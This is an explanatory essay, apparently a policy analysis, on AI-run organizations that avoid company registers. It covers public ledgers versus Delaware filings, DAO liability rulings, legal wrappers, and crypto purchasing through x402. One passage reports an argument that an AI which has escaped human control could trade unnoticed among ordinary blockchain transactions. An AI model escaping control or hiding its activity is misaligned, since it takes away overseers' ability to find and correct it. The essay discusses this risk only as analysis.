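The claim about offshore activity is the weakest part of the sponsors' case. Critics call it a false choice, because AI agents can already work inside companies that humans run. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem". Honest businesses might well prefer an AIC to an ordinary LLC if it made their legal position clearer. But to form one, they must first apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General and swear that they can shut the agent down, so the operators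 the sponsors worry about most seem the least likely to apply.

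## The case that a public ledger shows outsiders more than a company register, and the reply

The sponsors of Delaware's bill warn that AI-run organizations will otherwise move onto "anonymous infrastructure". If they mean public blockchains, many investigators would dispute the word "anonymous". A company's bank statements are private, but anyone can read the payments an organization makes on a public blockchain, so an AI-run organization might be easier to watch if it left the company register.

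### Why investigators like the ledger

Morell, Kirshner and Schoenberger made this case in *An Analysis of Bitcoin's Use in Illicit Finance* (April 2021). Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, had assumed that Bitcoin transfers were largely anonymous. He came to believe that if criminals all had to use one financial system, a blockchain would give police the best chance of catching them. The ledger keeps a permanent public record of every transaction, which can help investigators identify the people behind the payments when combined with subpoenas and other ordinary police tools.

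An official at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, told Morell's team that tracing crime through Bitcoin was easier than tracing it through cross-border bank payments, and far easier than tracing cash. Sigal Mandelker, a former senior Treasury official, agreed. A cross-border payment can leave records at several banks, and investigators may need a separate legal request for each bank.

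Because the ledger is permanent, investigators also don't have to be watching when transactions happen. If they learn in 2030 who controlled an address, they can go back and read all of its transactions from 2026.

Morell's sponsor had an interest in his conclusion. The Cipher Brief's *An Analysis of Bitcoin's Use in Illicit Finance* identifies it as the Crypto Council for Innovation, a lobbying group created by Coinbase and other firms. But organizations with less to gain hold milder versions of the same view. Global Witness, which campaigns against corruption, thinks crypto could be more transparent than ordinary currency in some ways, though it worries about money laundering. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) says the government uses public blockchain data to trace illicit activity and attribute it to someone.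 Since 2018 the Treasury has included blockchain addresses in its sanctions list, so exchanges can check payments against them.

A paper on the Wilson Center's website argues that blockchains offer an insight into crime that traditional finance "in its opacity, cannot match". It points out that analysts can put the illicit share of crypto transactions below 1%, while nobody has a comparable figure for banks. However, analysts can count only the crime they recognize. One firm told Morell's team that it missed no more crime than it detected, so the true figure could still be up to twice the estimate.

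Most of these people are comparing the ledger with banks and cash, not with a company register. Thomson Reuters, which sells investigation tools, comes closer to comparing it with a register. It argues that traditional financial crime disappears into offshore accounts and shell companies, whereas every suspicious payment on a blockchain leaves a permanent clue. Its example is Prince Holding Group, an alleged fraud network that authorities tied to $15 billion in bitcoin. It also credits the technology with revealing 76,000 fake social media accounts and the 1,250 phones that ran them from compounds in Cambodia, but investigators must have had other sources, because a ledger doesn't list phones.

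The case is strongest for an organization whose wallet address outsiders already know, such as a DAO that publishes the address of its treasury. Anyone could see where the ether stolen from The DAO went, though the ledger did not reveal who took it.

### What the ledger leaves out

Better Markets (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that blockchains show only the transfers between wallets. Police may be able to follow the money, but identifying the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it) is much harder.

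The ledger also shows little about what a payment was for. A transfer of 50,000 in stablecoins could be a fee, a loan or a bribe. It could also be an organization moving money between its own addresses, which an outsider might mistake for a sale. A DAO's proposals usually come with a description, but the code doesn't check that the description is true.

The ledger also omits agreements made elsewhere. An organization with $5 million in ether looks healthy, but it may have signed contracts by email that oblige it to pay $8 million next month. The ledger can also miss a change of owner, because a founder can sell the business by handing over the private key without making a transaction on the ledger.

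The number of addresses on a public ledger also doesn't show how many organizations use it, since one organization can hold many addresses. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, found that for the previous two years Bitcoin users had created more new addresses each month than they had made transactions. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had recommended a new key pair for every transaction so that observers could not link payments to a common owner.

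Harrigan and Fretter call Bitcoin a "double-edged sword for financial privacy", because users avoid banks but have to broadcast their transactions to the world. Many users also reuse addresses, which helps analysts group addresses by owner, though with some errors.

Marino and Juels argue that an AI that has escaped human control could trade without attracting attention, because its transactions would look much like everyone else's. Researchers would also struggle to estimate how many such systems there were, so governments would find it hard to decide how strongly to respond.

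According to the U.S. Treasury, companies that use tracing software reported that it often relies on probabilistic rules and may not cover every address, asset or blockchain. Tracing money from one blockchain to another is possible but tends to make the conclusions less certain. Some financial institutions check one product against another, and because there is no standard way to record evidence, they rely on imperfect methods such as saving screenshots.

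The case for visibility also depends on the organization choosing a transparent ledger. Some cryptocurrencies hide transaction details by design, and Morell and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that crime was shifting toward them.

### The two records side by side

Company registers vary a lot, so this comparison uses Delaware's. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions* and its *Certificate of Formation of a Limited Liability Company* (2023) set out what an LLC must file there. The table compares those filings with what Ethereum records about an organization that keeps its treasury on that blockchain.

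| | Delaware's register, for an LLC | Ethereum's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The company, its registered agent (who accepts court papers) and whoever signed the certificate, but not the owners | None, only addresses |
| Assets and payments | None | Every balance and transfer on Ethereum, but nothing held elsewhere |
| How current it is | As of the last filing, which may be years old | Usually up to date within minutes |
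| Who checks it | Officials, who require a filing in proper form but do not settle disputes about it | Computers on the network, which check the signature and the balance but not the owner or the purpose |
| Cost of a new entity | $110 to form it and $300 a year in tax, plus any fee for the agent | Nothing for an address, but a fee for each transaction |
| Who can compel a correction | A court | Normally nobody; a court can order whoever holds the key to repay money, but the original entry remains |

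The ledger clearly shows outsiders more about money. A stranger who knows an organization's ledger address can see what it holds there and when it last paid someone. Delaware records neither for an LLC. But the register is an easier place to start, because anyone can search it by company name for free and get the registered agent's name, street address and phone number. To use the ledger, they must first find out which ledger address to look up.

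Whether a company register names the people in charge depends on the jurisdiction and the type of company. Britain's register lists a company's officers. Delaware requires corporations, but not LLCs, to list their directors every year. Either list would tell outsiders more about who is in charge than the ledger does.

Cost matters more than it seems from the table. Creating a thousand wallet addresses would be free, but spreading a business across a thousand Delaware LLCs would cost $110,000 in formation fees and $300,000 a year in tax.

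### Registers are weak too

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Anonymous Shell Companies Finance Insurgents, Criminals, and Dictators* describes many shell companies as little more than an entry in a register and a name plate on a door. In *Unravelling the Magic of Shell Companies*, Kellerman looked up a firm called Crime Scene Cleaners Inc in Idaho's register and found its registered agent but nothing that would help untangle a complex ownership structure. He also complains that US states and territories collect inconsistent information.

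Congress tried to address this problem with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that the requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against US companies and their owners and exempted them in an interim rule.

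The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026) announced on 11 August a final rule that formally makes the exemption permanent, along with a plan to delete the information FinCEN had already collected about Americans. US companies had filed about 15 million reports by then. Some foreign companies still have to report their foreign owners. The Treasury argues that the requirement burdened law-abiding small businesses, that removing it will save billions of dollars a year, and that collecting the information indiscriminately would not have given police highly valuable information.

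Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to challenge the exemptions, which remain in force. The National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports their claim that the exemptions cover more than 99.9% of the entities that would otherwise report. FinCEN has said it will finish the deletion by February 2027, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the agency has started.

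Two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have filed their own suit. They argue that police cannot know in advance which companies will need investigating, so the government has to collect ownership information before anyone needs it. A public ledger records payments, but not owners. Without ownership records, the prosecutors say, investigators will have to subpoena one bank after another to find out who is behind a shell company.

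FinCEN's database was never open to the public, so its deletion makes little difference to a customer or a journalist. It matters to the police, but they can still subpoena banks. If an AI-run organization kept all its money in self-hosted wallets, there would be no bank to subpoena, although an exchange or a supplier might know who it was. The ledger therefore improves visibility most for the public, who could never see bank records. Police may well find a badly documented LLC with a bank account easier to identify than the owner of a wallet address.

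### From an address to whoever is in charge

To observe an AI-run organization through the ledger, an outsider has to do three things:

1. Group the addresses that one party controls, to see how much the organization holds and whom it pays.
2. Name the owner, by linking the group to a known person or organization.
3. Find out who directs it, meaning whether a person or an AI agent makes the decisions.

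Harrigan and Fretter describe a single method that groups addresses, names the groups and studies how money flows between them. They found that exchanges and other large services tend to form very large groups, so naming one such service identifies one party to a great many payments.

Suppose an analyst notices 300 addresses that trade with each other and concludes that they belong to one organization with $4 million. Some of the money came from an exchange, which tells the police that its customer was a Delaware LLC. The company register lists the LLC's registered agent and whoever signed its certificate. Neither the ledger nor the register shows whether the LLC's owner approves each trade or has left the whole business to an AI agent.

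Each step depends on the one before. If each worked four times out of five (an invented figure), the analyst would complete all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the 300 addresses actually belong to two organizations, the exchange may correctly identify the owner of one, and the police will still blame that owner for the other's payments.

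## How the law treats an organization that never registered

An investigator may find the people behind an unregistered organization that cheated a customer or broke a regulator's rules. Whether any of them can be made to pay depends mostly on the rules for people who do business together without filing anything. These rules are much older than blockchains, and US courts have so far applied them rather strictly to DAOs.

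### Partners by default

People can form a partnership by accident. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the state's definition, under which two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". If two friends buy a van and split what they earn from moving furniture, they are probably partners, even if neither has ever used the word.

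Partners in California are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts unless they have agreed otherwise, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them. If three equal partners owe $900,000 and two disappear, the third owes all $900,000 and must find the other two to recover their shares. If they had formed a company limited by shares, he would normally not be personally liable for its debts.

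Pao, Sugino and colleagues (2022) reported in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, a practice note for lawyers, that most lawyers expected courts to treat a DAO without a legal entity as a general partnership, which would leave its members with the liabilities of running a business. Pao and colleagues also thought such a DAO could have trouble signing contracts with outsiders, paying taxes, opening a bank account, holding assets off the blockchain and protecting its intellectual property.

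An unregistered AI-run organization can be a partnership only if at least two persons own it, and the law does not currently count an AI agent as a person. If a programmer is the sole owner of a business that his agents run, he has no partners and owes its debts himself. If he owns it with a friend, they are probably partners, even if the agents make every decision.

### A lawsuit delivered by chat box

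The Ooki DAO case comes close to directly testing whether a business can escape the law by ceasing to operate as a registered company. The business began as a registered company, bZeroX LLC, which ran software on Ethereum that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO, which went on offering the same trades and collecting fees. Kistner had said on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be nothing the founders could really do, because "we've given it all to the community".

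The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. A plaintiff normally has to deliver the court papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its discussion forum. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, objected that this would not reliably reach the token holders who voted. The fund and three other organizations, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, also argued that the DAO was not the kind of group that anyone could sue.

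Judge William Orrick rejected both arguments in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022). The DAO had chosen to communicate with the public through the chat box and the forum, and its members had clearly heard about the lawsuit, because they discussed it on the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond. But when Orrick learned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, he made the CFTC serve them too before he approved the service. He called this a "belt-and-suspenders" precaution, and it was possible only because the CFTC knew who two of the members were.

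The DAO also had to be something that a plaintiff can sue. California allows lawsuits against an unincorporated association, which is a group that has never registered as a company but acts under a common name. Orrick found that the CFTC had alleged enough to satisfy each part of the test:

- **Two or more persons.** The DAO consisted of its token holders, and none of the objectors claimed that the token holders were not persons.
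- **Mutual consent.** Anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could have sold the tokens or given them away.
- **A common lawful purpose.** The members' purpose was to govern the DAO. Voting against a proposal, or not voting at all, did not take a member out of the group.
- **Fairness.** The trading platform was allegedly operating in violation of federal law, and "someone must be responsible".

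Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. Orrick granted it in June 2023. His second ruling, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), held that the DAO counted as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act because the Act's definition includes associations. He imposed the maximum penalty for each of three violations:

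3 × $214,514 = $643,542

He also banned further violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website. According to the CFTC, the order applied to both the DAO and companies that provided web hosting or domain registration. The website order was probably the more practical part of the judgment, because a hosting company has an address and a reason to obey a court.

The judgment has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, it was a default judgment, so the court assumed that the CFTC's well-pleaded facts were true, and the four outside groups that contested the legal questions disputed few of those facts. Second, Orrick never decided that each token holder owed the penalty. In his earlier ruling, he had doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders hand over money from the treasury, since nobody had alleged that any one of them controlled it, so collecting money from a DAO is harder than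 winning a judgment against it.

### Which members have to pay

Nineteen users of the same trading platform sued its members for negligence after a theft in November 2021. A hacker had tricked one of the developers into opening an infected Word document, obtained a private key and taken about $55 million of the users' cryptocurrency. The nineteen had lost $1.7 million in total. The DAO approved a compensation plan, which the victims alleged would take thousands of years to repay them in full.

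In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California held that the victims had adequately alleged a duty to take reasonable care. The defendants argued that users kept custody of their own assets, but this defense was weak because one developer's key had given the hacker access to everything. The court dismissed Bean and two companies, though it allowed the victims to try again, and let the case against Kistner and two other companies go ahead.

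JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* reports that the court also found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership with its token holders as the partners. Read literally, this means someone who bought $50 worth of tokens could owe the victims all $55 million. Kistner's remarks about regulators seem to have annoyed the judge. *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, from the law firm Dechert, quotes the ruling's warning that "such evasion will be construed and enforced as a general partnership", but also cautions against reading too much into a decision made so early in a case.

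Lido DAO is much larger. It pools its users' ether, puts it up as collateral to help run Ethereum, and keeps a share of the rewards this earns. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that they were unregistered securities. One founder lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens, claiming they were Lido's partners.

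He did not claim that every token holder was a partner. His theory covered only those who could meaningfully participate in running the business, and Judge Vince Chhabria considered what each firm had allegedly done:

| Firm | Alleged purchase | Alleged part in running Lido | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million tokens, 10% of the total | Guided its development and contributed code | Stays in the case |
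| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Announced that it would take part in governance, and gave its view on what Lido should focus on | Stays in the case |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Voted its tokens in favor of selling itself more, and said it looked forward to being more active | Stays in the case, as a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Part of a sale of 30 million tokens | Nothing specific beyond buying tokens | Dismissed, but Samuels can ask to add it back |

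The firms argued that Lido could not be a partnership because a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy a token. Chhabria answered that the consent requirement is only a default rule, which the founders could have agreed to change. A court can infer such an agreement from how they set up the DAO. It also made no difference that the investors were companies, since a company can be a partner.

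Lido's founders had registered some companies, but only to operate a website, and according to the companies' own legal documents, they did not control Lido. Chhabria therefore did not accept the companies as evidence that the founders had chosen some other legal form for Lido itself. Registering a company alongside a DAO does not give the DAO's members limited liability if the company does not run the DAO's business.

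Like *Sarcuni*, this was a ruling on motions to dismiss, in which the court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that Chhabria relied chiefly on the claim that the firms "meaningfully participated" in governance. He left open whether the evidence would show a smaller partnership, perhaps of just the founders, or a larger one of every holder. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, thinks the case may still fail, and notes that the investors could have avoided the problem by forming a proper legal entity.

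The difference between the two rulings matters to small holders. Under *Sarcuni*, merely holding a token might be enough to make someone a partner, whereas Samuels' theory requires real influence. Neither offers much reassurance to the people behind an AI-run organization. A founder who chooses the AI model, holds the keys and can change the agent's instructions has more influence than any of the four investment firms.

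### When there is no human to find

A company called Dolphin CL appeared in the Lido case to argue that Lido was just autonomous software, so there was nobody to sue. Judge Chhabria disagreed because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, which he considered the actions of "an entity run by people".

An AI-run organization could make Dolphin's argument with more justification. If AI agents held all the tokens and did all the work, there would be no human votes or employees. The organization might also fail Orrick's test for an association, which requires two or more persons. None of these three cases involved such an organization, so they give little guidance on how a court would treat one.

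A court would probably look first for whoever set the organization up. A person who releases an AI agent that harms someone can be liable for his own carelessness, even if he is not anyone's partner. Orrick's view that someone must be responsible would also make a judge reluctant to conclude that nobody is. But looking to the founder only helps if he is alive, identifiable and within the court's reach.

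If there really is no one behind the organization, a court can still act against property and suppliers, as Orrick did with the website. The main obstacle to this is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Six users of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that makes payments harder to trace, sued after the Treasury put it on its sanctions list in 2022.

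The relevant sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something includes being able to keep others from using it. The developers had permanently given up the power to change the contracts at issue, so nobody could keep anyone from using them. The court concluded that these contracts were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

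The decision is too narrow to make an organization unstoppable. It applies only to code that nobody can alter, under one sanctions statute, and the court did not rule that the ether inside a smart contract has no owner. The decision also didn't protect Roman Storm, one of the developers, whom a New York jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business.

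An AI-run organization would also have trouble qualifying for the exception. An unalterable contract can only follow the rules it started with. To choose suppliers and change prices, an AI agent needs a key or a vote that lets it direct the money. Whoever controls that key or vote has something that looks much more like ownership.

### Contracts that software makes

An organization that buys and sells also needs to make agreements that courts will enforce. US law has long allowed software to make them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms.

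But the contract still needs parties. Under the federal E-Sign Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The software is a means of agreeing, and someone else has to be the buyer or seller.

Suppose an AI agent orders $40,000 worth of computing and promises to pay in 30 days. If a programmer runs the agent as his own business, he owes the money. If the agent acts for a DAO, the DAO's partners may owe the money. If the agent acts for nobody, the supplier has no one to sue, and the agent's organization can't sue if the supplier fails to deliver. A sensible supplier would ask for payment in advance, which works for a simple purchase but poorly for a long commitment such as a ten-year lease on a building.

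What a party knew can also matter. For example, a court may cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake. The leading case on how this rule applies to software is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange led the program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

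No human had agreed to the prices at the time, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew and intended from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had included an extreme price as a safeguard in case the market data failed, and had not been trying to exploit a mistake. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. One of the five judges disagreed because he thought any honest trader who had seen the prices would have known something had gone wrong.

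The majority's approach suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote, but it is much less suitable for an AI agent, whose developer may not know what it will offer or why. The trial judge had already noticed this and left open whether another rule should apply to a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Delaware's draft bill instead attributes knowledge to the agent itself. If a court applied *Quoine* to an AI agent, the developer's ignorance might protect the organization.

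### What the wrappers require

A legal wrapper, a legal entity set up to act for a DAO, deals with most of these problems. Several jurisdictions have laws for this purpose, which differ a lot in how much an organization has to file.

Wyoming passed the best known of these laws in 2021 and amended it a year later. It lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC. The original version offered a choice between a "member managed" company and an "algorithmically managed" one, run by a smart contract. The algorithmic form required smart contracts that could be updated, so a program like the one in *Van Loon* would not have qualified. The form was not written for AI, but an updatable smart contract could presumably be designed to take instructions from an AI agent.

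In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It is the most relevant form for an organization that wants to avoid the register, because it can have legal personality and limited liability without filing anything to form. However, it needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can run a profitable business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it can't pay its members dividends.

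The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state, passed its Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act in 2022. The act lets DAOs from anywhere in the world register as for-profit or nonprofit LLCs.

| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming DUNA | Marshall Islands DAO LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing needed to exist | Articles of organization | None | Certificate of formation |
| What it must disclose | That it is a DAO, its registered agent, and the public identifier of the smart contracts used to run it | Nothing to the register, though it can choose to file the name of an agent for court papers | Its local registered agent, and the identity of anyone with a large share of the votes (about a quarter), which is not public |
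| Notable restriction | The company dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year | At least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose | It must keep a registered agent in the country |

The Wyoming LLC is the most useful of these to outsiders who want to trace money, because it publishes the identifier of its smart contracts, which connects a name on a company register to an address on a blockchain. The DUNA may give outsiders less information than an ordinary company would.

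A DUNA is also a poor fit for most AI-run organizations. A programmer who owns a business alone doesn't have the 99 other members a DUNA requires, and would presumably want to keep the profits. He could run 100 copies of his agent and give each a token, but a court would be unlikely to count them as members, because an AI agent is not a legal person.

In a July 2024 scoping paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded that DAOs did not currently need a new type of legal entity. It found that the term "DAO" covers very different arrangements, some of which already use ordinary companies. The commission thought that the members of a DAO with no legal entity might be partners or form an unincorporated association, depending on the facts. It suggested reviewing whether existing company law could accommodate the technology better.

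### Why large DAOs adopted them

Some of the largest DAOs have chosen to have a legal entity. Arbitrum, which governs a network built on top of Ethereum, works through a Cayman Islands foundation company that can hire contractors and sign agreements on the DAO's behalf. Cayman law allows such a company to have no members, which sounds like Bayern's memberless LLC, but the company still needs directors and a licensed local secretary.

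Uniswap's DAO, which governs one of the biggest crypto trading systems, voted in September 2025 to become a DUNA called DUNI. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the system's development, had proposed the change to let the DAO make contracts and deal with its taxes, and to give people who took part in governance some protection from personal liability. The DAO set aside about $16.5 million in its tokens for taxes and legal costs, and hired Cowrie, a Wyoming firm, to handle administration.

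Uniswap had operated for years without a legal wrapper, so a DAO clearly can do quite well without one. But its members had a valuable treasury to protect, and they had to worry about possible tax debts and *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. The owner of a successful AI-run business would have similar worries, and could address many of them cheaply by forming an ordinary LLC.

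## What crypto assets alone can buy, and who can refuse or freeze them

An AI-run organization that never registers can still pay any supplier willing to take its crypto. The most accessible suppliers are smart contracts, which run the trading and lending known as decentralized finance, or DeFi, and generally accept any address that has the funds. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, contrasts this with ordinary finance, where a software agent must get through account opening, identity and money laundering checks, and decisions about who is liable for it before it can become a customer.

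But the organization can mostly buy only other crypto assets through DeFi. It has to buy almost everything else from companies and people, who vary a lot in how much they want to know about a customer.

### What sellers want to know

| What it needs | Will a seller take crypto from a buyer with no name? | Who is likely to demand identity |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models | Possibly, since some services take crypto and some sites sell single requests without an account | Services that tie access to a verified account |
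| Computing power | Possibly, since some newer cloud services take crypto | Hosts that check who is renting |
| Human labor | Plausibly, for a small online job paid in advance | The tax office, once the organization employs staff |
| Premises | Probably not for a long lease | The landlord and the insurer |
| Hardware | Plausibly, for ordinary goods | Whoever has to deliver it |
| Licences | No, because a licence belongs to a particular person or company | The authority that issues it |
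| Bank money | No, at least from a regulated bank | The bank, or the exchange that buys the crypto |

The evidence is best for the first two rows. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that accept crypto for access to AI models, and they say cloud services are starting to do the same for computing power. A service that takes crypto can still ask who is paying, and Qu and colleagues list accounts that require identity among the things that can stop an agent with plenty of money. An organization could depend less on model companies by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but it would then need more computing power and depend more on whoever rents it out.

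For labor, premises and hardware, the answers are judgments based on what each deal involves, not on a survey of sellers. A designer who gets $200 in stablecoins up front for a logo has little reason to ask who the client is. Employing the designer full time would require a named human, because a US employer needs a tax number and can't get one without naming a person. Hardware falls between these two cases, since a shop might sell a server for ether, but someone has to be at the delivery address to sign for it and plug it in.

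Licences and bank money are the hardest things to get without a name. Much crypto regulation applies to the businesses that exchange it. Allen and colleagues describe 2013 guidance in which the Treasury's FinCEN classified "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users". On that basis, an AI-run organization that spent its own ether on its own bills would probably count as a user. If it changed ether into dollars for customers, it would need to register and give a name.

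An organization that wants dollars for itself faces the same rules, since exchanges usually identify their customers. Marino and Juels think the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need to use an exchange. They are right, but this only helps when the payee accepts stablecoins, and a tax office usually won't.

### The DAO that tried to buy the Constitution

ConstitutionDAO is probably the best-known attempt to buy a physical object with a crypto treasury. A group formed it in November 2021 to buy an original printed copy of the United States Constitution at a Sotheby's auction. It raised $47 million in ether, lost to a bid of $43.2 million from the investor Kenneth Griffin, and disbanded that month.

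The group lost despite having $47 million because, the organizers explained, a higher bid would not have left enough to insure, store and transport the document. Ordinary businesses provide those services, and a smart contract can't sign an insurance policy or take delivery of a parcel, so a person or company would have had to do it for the DAO. The DAO also raised its money on a public ledger, where rival bidders could see roughly how high it could bid, which is a disadvantage at an auction.

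Refunds were expensive too. The median contributor had given $217, and one person reportedly paid $70 in network fees to contribute $200 and another $70 to get it refunded. Weeks later, contributors still had not claimed around $23 million, partly because of these fees.

The episode shows that strangers can raise a large sum very quickly without first becoming shareholders. It is much weaker evidence that a DAO can own a physical object, because this DAO never acquired the object and had human organizers to deal with Sotheby's.

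### Purchases of a few cents

Fees on some newer blockchains are now low enough for very small purchases. The payment protocol x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, relies on these low fees. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was reserved in the 1990s and hardly ever used.

Suppose an agent wants a company's latest sales figures from a data provider:

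1. The agent requests the figures from the provider's website.
2. The site replies with code 402, a price of 3 cents and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for 3 cents in stablecoins and the agent sends its request again.
4. A facilitator, which is a service that handles the payment for the site, puts the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network fee. The site then sends the figures.

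The agent doesn't open an account, and no human has to approve the purchase. This is the closest any option has come to letting customers buy anonymously.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, which sells tracing software. By September 2026, x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, Coinbase's own blockchain, and more than 165 million on all blockchains combined, worth over $50 million. About 87% of the payments on Base were for 10 cents or less. The largest category was access to AI models, followed by data and search services.

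On these figures, the average payment is about 30 cents. Most payments are far smaller, so a minority of larger ones must account for most of the money. More seriously, the payments may not be purchases.

### How much of it is trade

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where each payer's money came from and where each seller's money went, and asked whether the payment had reached anyone outside the payer's own group of linked addresses. They sorted the payments into three categories:

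- 21.2% were fictitious. An address paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop of addresses and never left it.
- 63.8% were internal, meaning that the payer and the seller belonged to the same linked group. Some of this may be innocent, such as a platform moving money between its customers' wallets, but it isn't evidence of independent trade.
- 15.0% had no established link between payer and seller. These payments may be real purchases, or the researchers may have missed the link.

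Fictitious payments make up 54.1% of the total by value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of real trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name from the main public catalog. The true value of real trade lies somewhere between these two figures.

Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing the entire payment count would cost facilitators about $355,583 in fees. They conclude that the number of payments mainly measures the incentive to make them.

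The catalog of things for sale also offers less than its size suggests. It listed 25,163 items on Base in June 2026, but payments for them went to only 811 different recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 still asked for payment. An AI-run organization could probably find a search service or a data feed there, but it couldn't equip a business.

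In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a post for the tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate how much of the trade came from AI agents. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. He removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

A simple script can make the same payments as an AI agent, so Hodge used two tests. The lenient one counts any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, which gives a share of 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. The strict one also requires that the payer kept this up for months and either appears in a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller, which gives 0.6%, or about $154,000. Hodge admits that he may have missed some agents, because one that buys the same thing at the same price every day would look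 like a script. Still, he estimates that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402.

Agents moved very little of the money counted in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), so its large total does not contradict this. Bitquery counted 18.3 million payments on five blockchains in August by including every payment with the same technical form, and almost all of the money passed through a single bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Bitquery estimates that agents moved about the price of a used car. Ling and colleagues had the same problem on Base, where their total rose from $44 million to $772 million when they counted every transfer with the right technical marker, regardless of who had handled it.

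None of these studies covers agents that pay suppliers by direct transfer, so they don't measure everything that agents buy with crypto. But x402 was supposed to be the easy case, because software can handle the seller's price list, the payment and the delivery. The technology works, but so far few agents seem to be using it to buy much.

### Paying by card instead

OpenAI has meanwhile been trying to let agents shop with ordinary cards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's first attempt, Instant Checkout, made too many errors, that few merchants adopted it because of the fee, and that the company retired it in March 2026. In June, OpenAI and Visa announced that users would be able to link their Visa cards to ChatGPT.

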